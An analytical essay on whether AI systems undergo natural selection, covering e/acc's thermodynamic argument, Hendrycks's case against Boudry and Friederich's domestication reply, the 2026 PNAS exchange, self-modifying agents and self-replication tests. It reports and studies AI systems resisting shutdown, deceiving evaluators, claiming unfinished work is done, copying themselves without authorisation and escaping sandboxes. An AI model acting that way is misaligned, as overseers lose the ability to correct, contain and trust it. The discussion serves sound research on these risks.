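A model with one particle and three positions in a row shows the mechanism. The particle starts in the middle, with a barrier of the same height on each side. An outside force then makes the left-hand position and its barrier rise and fall together. While they are low, the particle can easily hop left, where it drops into the lower position and releases heat. To get back, it has to climb a barrier of the full original height. If that height is 10 kT and the force raises and lowers the barrier by 5 kT,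 a hop to the left is 148 times as likely as a hop to the right when the left barrier is lowest, and about 27 times as likely on average.

Some arrangements of many particles absorb more energy than others because they vibrate at the same frequency as the outside force, much as a swing goes higher if someone pushes it in time. The absorbed energy carries the particles over barriers they would rarely cross otherwise. Once they have given off that energy as heat, they cannot use it to cross back, so over time their arrangement comes to reflect the outside force.

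Perunov and colleagues stress that their argument makes no reference to self-replication or natural selection, whereas Lotka's principle is about competing organisms. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) later found the same pattern in a simple quantum system.

### From a physical tendency to a forecast and a duty

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism and based its argument on England's idea. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, dissipative adaptation means that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to entropy. The notes treat evolution as a special case of this and intelligence as a means of finding more energy. They extend the idea to firms and states, which they call "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. They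 describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation.

The notes then use the forecast to argue that people should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the growth of civilisation, and should oppose heavy regulation of technology. Against regulation, Verdon cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster in a population whose members differ more in fitness. He argues that regulation reduces such differences. But fitness in Fisher's theorem is only the rate of copying, so the spread of fraudulent businesses would also raise average fitness if they multiplied faster than honest ones.

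The forecast goes well beyond the physics. The exponential in Crooks's relation compares a path with its own reversal. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, cites a referee's point that this does not show that a path which absorbs work is more likely than a completely different path from the same start. Marsh also describes a simulation by Kachman, Owen and England in which absorbed energy drove lasting change, but the final states absorbed energy less well than the earlier ones. Similarly, a loud note at the right pitch can make a wine glass vibrate until it shatters, and the fragments then barely respond to the note. So even where dissipative adaptation occurs, energy use won't necessarily keep rising.

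The formula is also hard to use for prediction. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the ease of return seems to require every transition rate in the system, and anyone who knew all of those could simulate the system directly. The derivation assumes an outside force and surroundings that absorb heat. Earth has both, since sunlight arrives and heat leaves for space, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy.

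For the question of AI and humans, the more important gap is that the result does not predict which lineage the energy will flow through. Perunov and colleagues note that whales and phytoplankton flourish in the same ocean in very different ways and depend on each other, so it makes no sense to ask which is fitter. Their method treats both as arrangements of atoms and does not require deciding where one replicator ends and another begins. A civilisation that uses a thousand times as much energy as today's could consist of humans with AI tools, AI systems alone, or some mixture. The formula gives the same result for each if they absorb and release energy equally well.

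Even a correct forecast would not by itself give people a duty to bring about what it predicts. Critics use the term "naturalistic fallacy" for inferring what people ought to do from what nature does. In a comment under Verdon's notes, a reader imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that is no reason to let her die.

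### How accelerationists reply

A common reply to the charge of naturalistic fallacy is that resistance is futile. A commenter in the online discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that accelerationists answer the charge by arguing that people who fight the universe will lose. This changes the subject from whether the outcome is good to whether anyone can avoid it. It also weakens the call to action, because if nobody can prevent the outcome, accelerating only brings it sooner.

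Verdon gave a fuller answer in a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold. He regards pleasure and pain as noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist, and he would rather measure persistence directly, by the free energy a civilisation captures. He compares critics who find this insufficiently human-centred to people who objected when Galileo argued that the Earth was not the centre of the universe. But astronomers can establish the Earth's position by observation, whereas measuring captured energy doesn't show that more of it is better. Even if pain evolved because it helped animals survive, people may still mind it for its own sake.

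Some of Verdon's defenders do not rely on energy alone. In a comment under the post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one says that Verdon does not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. This makes consciousness a second measure of value, and the two could conflict if unconscious machines captured more energy.

In the same podcast interview, Verdon says that people may refuse to "accelerate", but that others will then do so and leave them behind. He sums this up as "accelerate or die". His argument is that faster-growing groups will outcompete slower-growing ones. This depends on how selection among groups works and how it affects their members, not on thermodynamics.

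### Selection among groups

Multilevel selection is selection that acts at two or more levels at once, for instance among the members of each group and among the groups. Selection at one level can favor a trait that selection at another level disfavors.

Two hypothetical groups each have 100 members, some restrained and others greedy. A greedy member always leaves more copies than a restrained member of the same group. But both types leave more copies in a group with many restrained members, perhaps because restrained members leave a shared food supply in better condition. In group 1, restrained members multiply by 2.0 in a round and greedy members by 2.2. In group 2, which is mostly greedy, the figures are 1.0 and 1.2.

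| | Restrained members | Greedy members | Restrained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 80 → 160 | 20 → 44 | 80% → 78% |
| Group 2 | 20 → 20 | 80 → 96 | 20% → 17% |
| Both groups | 100 → 180 | 100 → 140 | 50% → 56% |

The restrained share falls within each group but rises overall because group 1, where most of the restrained members live, grows to 204 while group 2 grows only to 116. If the mix inside each group had stayed the same, the faster growth of group 1 would have raised the overall restrained share to 58%. The greedy members' advantage within the groups lowered that figure by 2 percentage points. The Price equation separates these two effects for any number of groups.

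Greedy replicators gained share within each group, while restrained ones gained share of the total population. Accurate measurements at the two levels would therefore support opposite conclusions about which type was winning.

The restrained members' success may not last, however. If the groups stay separate and the same multipliers apply every round, the overall restrained share peaks at about 68% in round 5. By then almost everyone belongs to group 1, where greedy members are slowly becoming more common, so the overall restrained share starts to fall. It drops below half in round 15. In reality it would probably drop sooner, because group 1 would grow more slowly as it filled with greedy members.

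Restraint can keep spreading if new groups regularly form and restrained members mostly end up together, as the frugal *Lactococcus* cells did in their droplets. If members instead mixed at random into large new groups, all the groups would have nearly the same composition and grow at nearly the same rate. Restraint would then decline, because greedy members would still have the advantage within each group.

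Another way to protect restraint is to stop greedy members from copying faster than their neighbours. If greedy members multiplied by 2.0 in group 1 and by 1.0 in group 2, the restrained share would reach 60% after one round and keep rising towards 80%.

### Models, firms and states

AI systems face selection at several levels. Developers and users choose among models, customers and investors choose among the firms that make or use them, and rivalry affects which states gain power. *Machine Evolution* illustrates the first kind of choice with smartphones. Buyers preferred touchscreens to physical keypads, manufacturers kept the feature in later models, and touchscreens became dominant without any buyer having to care about the overall trend.

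The two-group example also applies to firms. Suppose greedy models use far more computing power than restrained ones and give slightly better answers. Within each firm, teams keep switching to the greedy models because someone else pays for the electricity. But if the extra electricity costs more than customers will pay for the better answers, the firms with the most greedy models grow more slowly. Greedy models could then gain share within every firm while losing it across the industry. If customers will pay more than the extra cost, greedy models gain share at both levels.

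Verdon relies on selection among firms when he argues that markets will make AI safe. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable products and the market will favour systems that do what their users want. The commenter who defended him sees this as the main disagreement with his critics, who doubt that markets will align AI with human interests. The mechanism works when buyers notice a fault and are harmed by it themselves. A system that serves its owner well but harms strangers, or raises their electricity prices, can still succeed in the market unless the law makes the owner pay for the damage.

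The speed of selection at each level also affects which level prevails. A developer can replace a model in days, whereas a badly run firm may survive for years and a badly run state for generations. In the two-group example, selection among groups favored restraint at first but failed to sustain it after many rounds of copying within them. If models go through many rounds of selection before a firm suffers in the market, resource-hungry models may already have taken over in that firm and its rivals.

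The larger unit also has an advantage, though, because the people who run a firm or a state can set rules for what happens inside it. A firm can charge each team for the computing power it uses, which removes the team's reason to prefer resource-hungry models. A state can tax computing power or ban certain systems in every firm at once. These rules override selection at the lower level as long as someone enforces them.

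A state that adopts such rules may fall behind its rivals. Steve Hsu, the physicist who interviewed Verdon for Manifold, imagines one region of the world that slows AI down and another that develops it as fast as possible. He expects the second to dominate and the first to become irrelevant. Preventing this would require all regions to follow the same rule, which Hsu thinks would take a world government. Verdon objects that a government that powerful would attract people who want to abuse it.

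Some people who favour technological progress reject the choice between full speed and central control. In a 2026 debate, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued for "d/acc", a more careful kind of acceleration that tries to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control over AI. The two men disagreed about whether people can steer acceleration. If people can slow some technologies and speed up others, total growth does not determine which systems grow.

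### Two states run by AI

The Scientific American essay gives a starker version of Hsu's race. It describes two hypothetical states run by AI systems, where humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's every need. The other spends less on its people and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology. The second state becomes more powerful, may take over the first, and may eventually dispense with its own humans.

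Suppose both states start with the same population and an output of 100, and each state's annual growth rate is 6% times the fraction of output it reinvests. The serving state spends half its output on people and reinvests the other half, so it grows at 3% a year. The investing state spends a tenth on people and reinvests the rest, so it grows at 5.4%.

| Year | Serving state: output | Serving state: spent on people | Investing state: output | Investing state: spent on people |
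| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 438 | 219 | 1,387 | 139 |
| 100 | 1,922 | 961 | 19,233 | 1,923 |

After a century, the serving state produces 9% of the two states' combined output. This relative displacement follows from the growth rates alone. Yet people in the serving state receive about 19 times as much as at the start. From about year 70, the investing state spends more on its people than the serving state does, because its economy is so much larger that a tenth of its output exceeds half of the serving state's.

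For people to lose what they have, the investing state would have to do something more, such as conquer its rival, as the essay suggests, buy up land and energy that the rival's people need, or stop spending on its own people. In the example, ending that spending would raise its growth only from 5.4% to 6%, but a rival willing to do so would grow relative to it every year. This advantage exists because the people in the example use resources and produce nothing. The essay therefore advises humans to stay economically relevant, which is also a central concern in research on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over human roles.

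The comparison with evolution is weaker for states than for models. A flask may hold billions of bacteria, so a small difference in growth rate has a predictable effect. There are only about 200 states, they seldom produce new states that resemble them, and one war or treaty can outweigh decades of slightly faster growth. A state can also change its policy. If the serving state's government saw its rival pulling ahead in year 20, it could raise reinvestment for a time, seek allies, or negotiate limits on both sides.

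## Whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

AI models, prompts and agents are far more numerous than states, and people copy them constantly. Premise 3 of the argument is that they are, or will become, a population under selection. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this in the minimal sense of Lewontin's three conditions, but they disagree about who does the selecting. This matters because a population that people breed for obedience can evolve in the opposite direction from one that copies itself unsupervised, even if both meet the conditions.

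### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. He thinks they will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They will inherit features because developers build new versions on old ones. He also counts looser resemblances as inheritance, such as when developers train a system from scratch but reuse the architecture and data of earlier systems. Finally, he expects some systems to spread faster because they are more accurate, cheaper or harder to switch off.

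The traits that help a system spread may not be ones users want. Hendrycks points out that training rewards systems for answers that people believe are right, which favours telling people what they want to hear. He also imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so entangled in daily operations that shutting it down would disrupt them. Operators will shut down the first kind more often, so the second becomes more common even if nobody prefers it.

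Developers could refuse to copy systems with bad traits, but Hendrycks thinks competition leaves them little room to do so. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells them not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options and will tend to earn more. He sees the same pressure in the history of the field. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its makers could inspect. Later systems learned their own methods from data and performed better, but their makers understood them less. He concludes that competition determines most of what developers select, so that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

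The history shows that developers have given up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will give up obedience, because customers quickly notice when a system ignores their instructions.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps spread the information an agent carries, whatever its effect on anyone's welfare. A bee that dies defending its hive is selfish in this sense because its relatives carry much of the same information. AI systems that help one another but not humans are also selfish, as is a system that helps engineers build more capable successors that people find harder to interpret. The claim that selection favours selfish systems is therefore easier to establish and less alarming than it sounds.

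Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect humans. One is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so help has to be worth more than twice what it costs. Two copies of one AI model have a relatedness of 1, and almost any useful help between them passes the test. Between an AI system and a human the figure is zero, and no help passes. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.)

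Another mechanism is reciprocity, in which one party helps another and expects something back. Hendrycks thinks this will work only while humans have something to offer. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and he expects much more capable AI systems to see humans similarly. Group selection has the same weakness, because a mixed group of humans and AI systems would have to outcompete groups made up only of AI systems. Group selection can also worsen relations between groups. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop but vicious towards others.

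These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems would start cooperating with humans if nobody selected for it, but they are much weaker when people do. A sheepdog isn't related to its owner, yet it helps with the sheep because generations of shepherds bred from the dogs that helped.

### How Darwinian AI development is

The comparison with dogs is central to Boudry and Friederich's reply in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that these conditions are minimal and that Hendrycks draws conclusions that hold only for a narrower class of processes.

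To describe that class, they use an idea from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, so that a process can be more or less Darwinian. The dimensions include:

- how accurately parents' features are copied;
- whether small changes in design make small changes in fitness;
- whether some parts of an organism specialise in reproduction, as egg and sperm cells do;
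- whether individuals succeed because of their own features or by luck.

Some processes only marginally meet at least one of the conditions for natural selection. Empires can grow at different rates without clearly having offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without producing new variants.

Boudry and Friederich add two more dimensions, which are how much inheritance passes sideways between lineages and how far intelligent agents direct the process. Their comparison comes out roughly as follows:

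| | Typical Darwinian population | AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, regulators and customers |

The first three differences don't make AI evolution safer and may make it faster. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics sooner when they can pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might similarly predict which functions it needs to survive and then find code that provides them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design, without relying on chance mutations.

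Boudry and Friederich agree that the last row matters most. They argue that even if variation is random, intelligent selectors can determine which traits succeed.

### Domestication

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

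Domestication can reverse the usual results of selection. In many dog breeds, people killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and later generations became meek and obedient. This process still met all of Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He uses the minimal definition to show that natural selection applies to AI systems, then predicts their traits as if nobody were choosing among them. In his defense, Hendrycks cites Godfrey-Smith's view that biology has no theoretical need to separate natural from artificial selection. Even if that is so, predicting whether a dog will be aggressive requires knowing which traits its breeder wanted.

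Domestication does not necessarily make AI systems safe. People bred some dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could likewise select AI systems for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction.

Hendrycks believes that competition leaves the breeders no choice. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive markets. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, regulators set standards, and courts make companies pay damages. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But a plane crash is visible and harms the airline's own customers, so the comparison is weaker for AI systems that harm outsiders or whose faults take years to show.

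Boudry and Friederich themselves point out two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators cannot list the ways it might fail, whereas they can for a reactor. Engineers also understand a reactor much better than the inside of a large AI model. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing anything about DNA. They also mention that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident. This example weakens their case, because it shows that a breeder can control every act of reproduction and still produce a dangerous trait that nobody selected for.

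Boudry and Friederich's reassurance is also conditional. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would expect the systems to evolve a drive to preserve themselves and to resist being switched off. They call this "going feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that it could gravely endanger human societies.

They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would not be blind even without humans in charge. But planning within each lineage doesn't stop selection between lineages. If ten systems each design their own successors, and one plans for more copies than the others do, its descendants will become more common, however carefully the other nine have planned.

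### The exchange of 2026

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller and colleagues made a distinction very close to Boudry and Friederich's. In their "breeder" scenarios humans control selection, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios selection is uncontrolled, as in Tierra. They warned that AI development might soon move from breeding to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their main arguments and answers each one. He later condensed his answer into a letter, which PNAS published in July with a reply.

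Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), and many users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. They say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that nobody centrally controlled the breeding of dogs or medieval crops either. Thousands of breeders made their own choices, and because their tastes differed, they produced many breeds rather than one dominant type.

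His reply works for traits on which breeders disagree. But if nearly all users prefer agents that are cheap and don't give up easily, their thousands of separate choices select for those traits just as a single breeder's choice would. Decentralised breeding also makes mistakes harder to reverse, because a company cannot recall copies of a model that others have downloaded the way it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

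The next objection is that selection continues after release. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, by people with bad aims, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He thinks there is no more reason to call such systems selfish than to say that poodles' genes manipulate people who like fluffy dogs. Müller and colleagues are less sure that the breeder is always in charge. They ask whether people controlled cannabis or the plant controlled them when they bred it for a stronger effect.

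Boudry is right that these cases count as human-controlled selection, because people set the criteria. The objection still weakens his reassurance, which relied on developers and customers wanting docile systems. If later users want something else, they can breed the docility out.

The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence makes AI systems harder to control. Animal breeders mostly selected for traits such as milk yield or fur colour, which didn't affect whether people could control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues point out that humans' greater cognitive ability is what lets them control other animals. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and programs that can beat any grandmaster are no harder to control than the early ones.

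Chess programs, however, can act only on a chessboard. An agent that writes software and uses the internet can act on the files, accounts and networks through which people control it. A more skilful agent may find more ways around a restriction that blocks its task, even if it has no goal of dominating anyone. Chess programs show that intelligence doesn't always weaken control, but they provide little evidence about agents like these.

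According to the HUN-REN announcement, imperfect control of reproduction also selects for systems that can escape it. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of a system are running, and 100 of them have an inherited trait that helps them avoid deletion. A clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. About 1,000 ordinary and 50 resistant copies survive, so the resistant share rises from 0.01% to about 5%. If both kinds then multiply at the same rate and a second clean-up removes the same proportion of each, the resistant share reaches about 96%. Boudry accepts this for systems that have already gone feral, and compares it to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

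In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry put more weight on testing. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour alone, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Even if a system passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 10 million uses a day, that would mean 3,000 failures daily.

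In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that testing AI systems by their behaviour carries risks, but says that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by temperament without knowing any genetics. A developer's mistake can affect far more people than a breeder's single dangerous dog, because a misjudged model may give the same fault to millions of users on the same day.

Deception would make behavioural tests even less reliable. Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, gives AI systems leverage over humans and could help them gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks current language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and so produce deceptive text where a person might lie. He adds that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, which makes deception a disadvantage. He and Friederich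 had also called one version of the worry circular, because a system that hides its selfishness during testing must already be selfish.

The charge of circularity is fair if deception is supposed to explain where selfishness first came from. But retraining can remove only the deception that developers detect. If a system behaves better in tests than in use, developers will keep copying it, so selection by testing fails whether or not the system has a motive to deceive.

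### The Darwin Gödel Machine

One research system is hard to classify. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves by rewriting its own code. The program is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the program tries changes and measures the results.

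It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that tells the model how to work and gives it tools. The language model never changes, but the agent can edit the rest. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent.
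3. The new agent attempts a set of coding problems, with more problems if it does well.
4. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and pick the best. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so keeping only the top scorer in each round would have eliminated that lineage.

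The agents vary, inherit most of their code and leave different numbers of offspring, so all of Lewontin's conditions hold. Müller and colleagues treat the system as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees, because researchers chose the coding tests, and scores on those tests largely determine which agents reproduce. He likens the system to corn breeding.

The details mostly support Boudry. The agents cannot edit the rule that picks parents, and the rule favours agents with high scores and few existing offspring. An agent that solves half the problems but already has four offspring can be less likely to reproduce than one that solves 30% and has none. The rule is designed to hold back the prolific types that would take over an uncontrolled population. The agents also ran in isolated environments with time limits, and one run took about two weeks.

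Müller and colleagues have a stronger case on variation. No person designed the individual changes, so the system produces new variants very differently from ordinary engineering, though it selects among them in a similar way. Even so, selection does not depend entirely on human preferences. An agent that loses the ability to edit code has no offspring, just as a sterile animal has none, and this would be true without any researchers. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests fail to capture safety, repeated self-modification could make bad traits worse over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own experiments.

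Later systems let agents control more of the process. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which was fixed in the original system. The tests and the rule for picking parents stayed fixed in the main experiments, but the paper also reports preliminary work in which the system could modify that rule. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works.

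If a system could rewrite both the tests and the rule for picking parents, people would no longer control selection, even if the system ran in a sandbox. They could still switch it off.

### What selection in machine learning acts on

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also draws on Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that have to survive. During ordinary training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it makes fewer errors. If the model answers badly, the algorithm adjusts it instead of replacing it with another model. Between training runs, engineers keep the architectures and methods that worked best.

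Drexler adds that a single AI product may combine dozens of models that each run briefly for one job and together form no lasting individual. Boudry concludes that a model which deceives its users gains no evolutionary advantage, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds.

Drexler's point is a good reason not to expect a trained model to have an animal's instincts just because training resembles evolution. But Boudry's conclusion goes too far, because once models are on the market, people keep using some and drop others, and developers build on the ones that succeed. A model that convinces users it has finished a task when it hasn't may well keep more users, at least until they find out.

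Selection also doesn't require individuals that last. Boudry and Friederich themselves explain that organisms are too short-lived to count as selfish replicators, whereas genes last because organisms keep copying them. Likewise, a prompt or a set of parameters can outlast the many brief runs in which a computer uses it.

### How near uncontrolled copying is

For uncontrolled selection, AI systems would have to copy themselves without permission, and the copies would have to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how fast they spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators look for these features directly. They would ask whether a system can:

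- create new instances of itself;
- pass on its prompts, memories or code;
- change what it passes on;
- come under pressures that favour some versions over others;
- reach outside resources such as cloud services.

They sum this up in the question "Can this system become a lineage?"

The most systematic evidence is about the first and last of these. *RepliBench* is a set of 86 tasks covering the skills a model would need to obtain resources, copy its parameters out of a developer's computers, start running elsewhere and stay running. The five leading models in the original study did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which created the test, also published results from the third quarter of 2025 for the five models that scored highest at the time. These models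 were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep access to the computers that ran them.

Those results are now more than a year old. The AI Security Institute tests each skill separately, in a sandbox and partly with simulated services. A model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that passes them all might still fail to combine the skills, or never try to replicate. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for self-replication, under which a model must make a working copy of itself and be able to keep replicating across different computing environments.

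In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite two other experiments that tested copying more directly. In one, AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to. In the other, they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Müller and colleagues describe this as "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

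AI systems also got out of test environments in mid-2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cites another case, in which a system running OpenAI models left its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader calls this functional self-preservation and replication.

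Neither incident is an example of evolution, because neither account describes a population of copies that inherited different traits and spread at different rates. The incidents do show that containment can fail, which would make uncontrolled copying easier.

| Case | Makes its own copies | Copies inherit differences | Some types spread faster | Who sets the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
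| Commercial AI models | No, people copy them | Yes | Yes | Developers and users |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, in a sandbox | Yes | Yes | Researchers |
| Tierra | Yes, in a sandbox | Yes | Yes | Nobody, within limits that Ray set |
| Self-copying experiments | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | No selection shown |

So premise 3 is already true of AI systems under human-controlled selection. Uncontrolled selection has occurred in simple digital worlds such as Tierra, but evidence up to late 2026 does not show it among modern AI systems outside a sandbox.

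The main remaining disagreement is how long that will last. Müller and colleagues asked in their April paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled the reproduction of AI systems from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was instead that, before the pandemic, scientists knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and governments could have restricted those routes. They think the stakes are too high to wait for clearer evidence.

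Boudry is calmer about the consequences, but he finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. A reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that such systems might keep some of their docility, just as feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred to be friendly.

How long AI systems stayed docile would depend on how many generations passed and whether docility slowed their spread. Dogs take a year or more to produce a new generation and must wait for useful mutations. An AI system that copied itself and could also rewrite its code, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine do, might produce a new generation within hours.

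## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

How fast docility would fade depends on growth rates and on how much offspring differ from their parents, and it cannot be worked out from verbal arguments alone. The economist Tyler Cowen complained in April 2023 that Hendrycks had made his case entirely in words, although he could have adapted many models from biology and economics. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked for a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. The model would also let people use principal-agent contracts, in which an employer who cannot watch a worker closely ties pay to results. Cowen thought such contracts might get the best possible work out of AI systems that are indifferent to risk. Systems that dislike risk would do too little, but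 people would stop investing in any that did nothing.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation, named after George Price, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. The change is the sum of a selection effect, which arises because some types leave more copies than others, and a transmission effect, which arises because offspring differ from their parents. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

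change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is a type's trait, f is its fitness, f̄ is the population's average fitness, and z′ is the average trait among the type's offspring. The covariance is positive if types with a high z leave more copies. The last average weights each parent by its number of offspring.

Fisher's theorem follows if the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so:

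change in f̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + average of (f′ − f)

If offspring are exact copies, the last term is zero. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. Verdon cited this theorem to argue against regulation.

Suppose half the members of a population leave one copy each and the other half leave two. Average fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so with exact copying the average rises by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. If offspring are on average 0.3 less fit than their parents, the average falls by about 0.13, even though the fitter half leaves twice as many offspring.

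In biology, most mutations that affect fitness lower it, so mutation works against selection. A very fit type can therefore lose to a less fit one that tolerates mutations better. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a type whose genes vary in several dimensions. With two dimensions, a type with a fitness of 10 that a typical mutation badly damages grows by a factor of 3.8 a generation. A type with a fitness of 5 that tolerates mutations ten times as large grows by a factor of 4.5 and outcompetes the first. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirm it.

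An AI system that designs its successor could make far larger changes in one generation than a mutation does, so the transmission effect might outweigh selection, for better or worse.

### Programs that design their successors

Harris represents all possible programs as points on an endlessly branching tree. The number of programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Almost none of them would do anything, and only a minuscule fraction of those that did could design successors, but the total is so vast that Harris still expects many that can. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that depend only on its own code. People then decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. People therefore control how many descendants a program has but not what they are like. This gives the model Cowen's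 first feature, since people can give the most computing power to the systems that please them.

A program's own fitness does not determine its long-run success. Suppose program P leaves 4 descendants, and they and all later descendants leave 1 each. Program Q leaves only 1 descendant, but that descendant and all later ones leave 2 each. The two lines are equal in size after three generations, and after ten Q's line is 128 times as large as P's.

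Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. If one copy of a program has Z(s) descendants after s generations, then

lineage exponent = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

A program's exponent is the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies each generation, which is 1 for P and 2 for Q. A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

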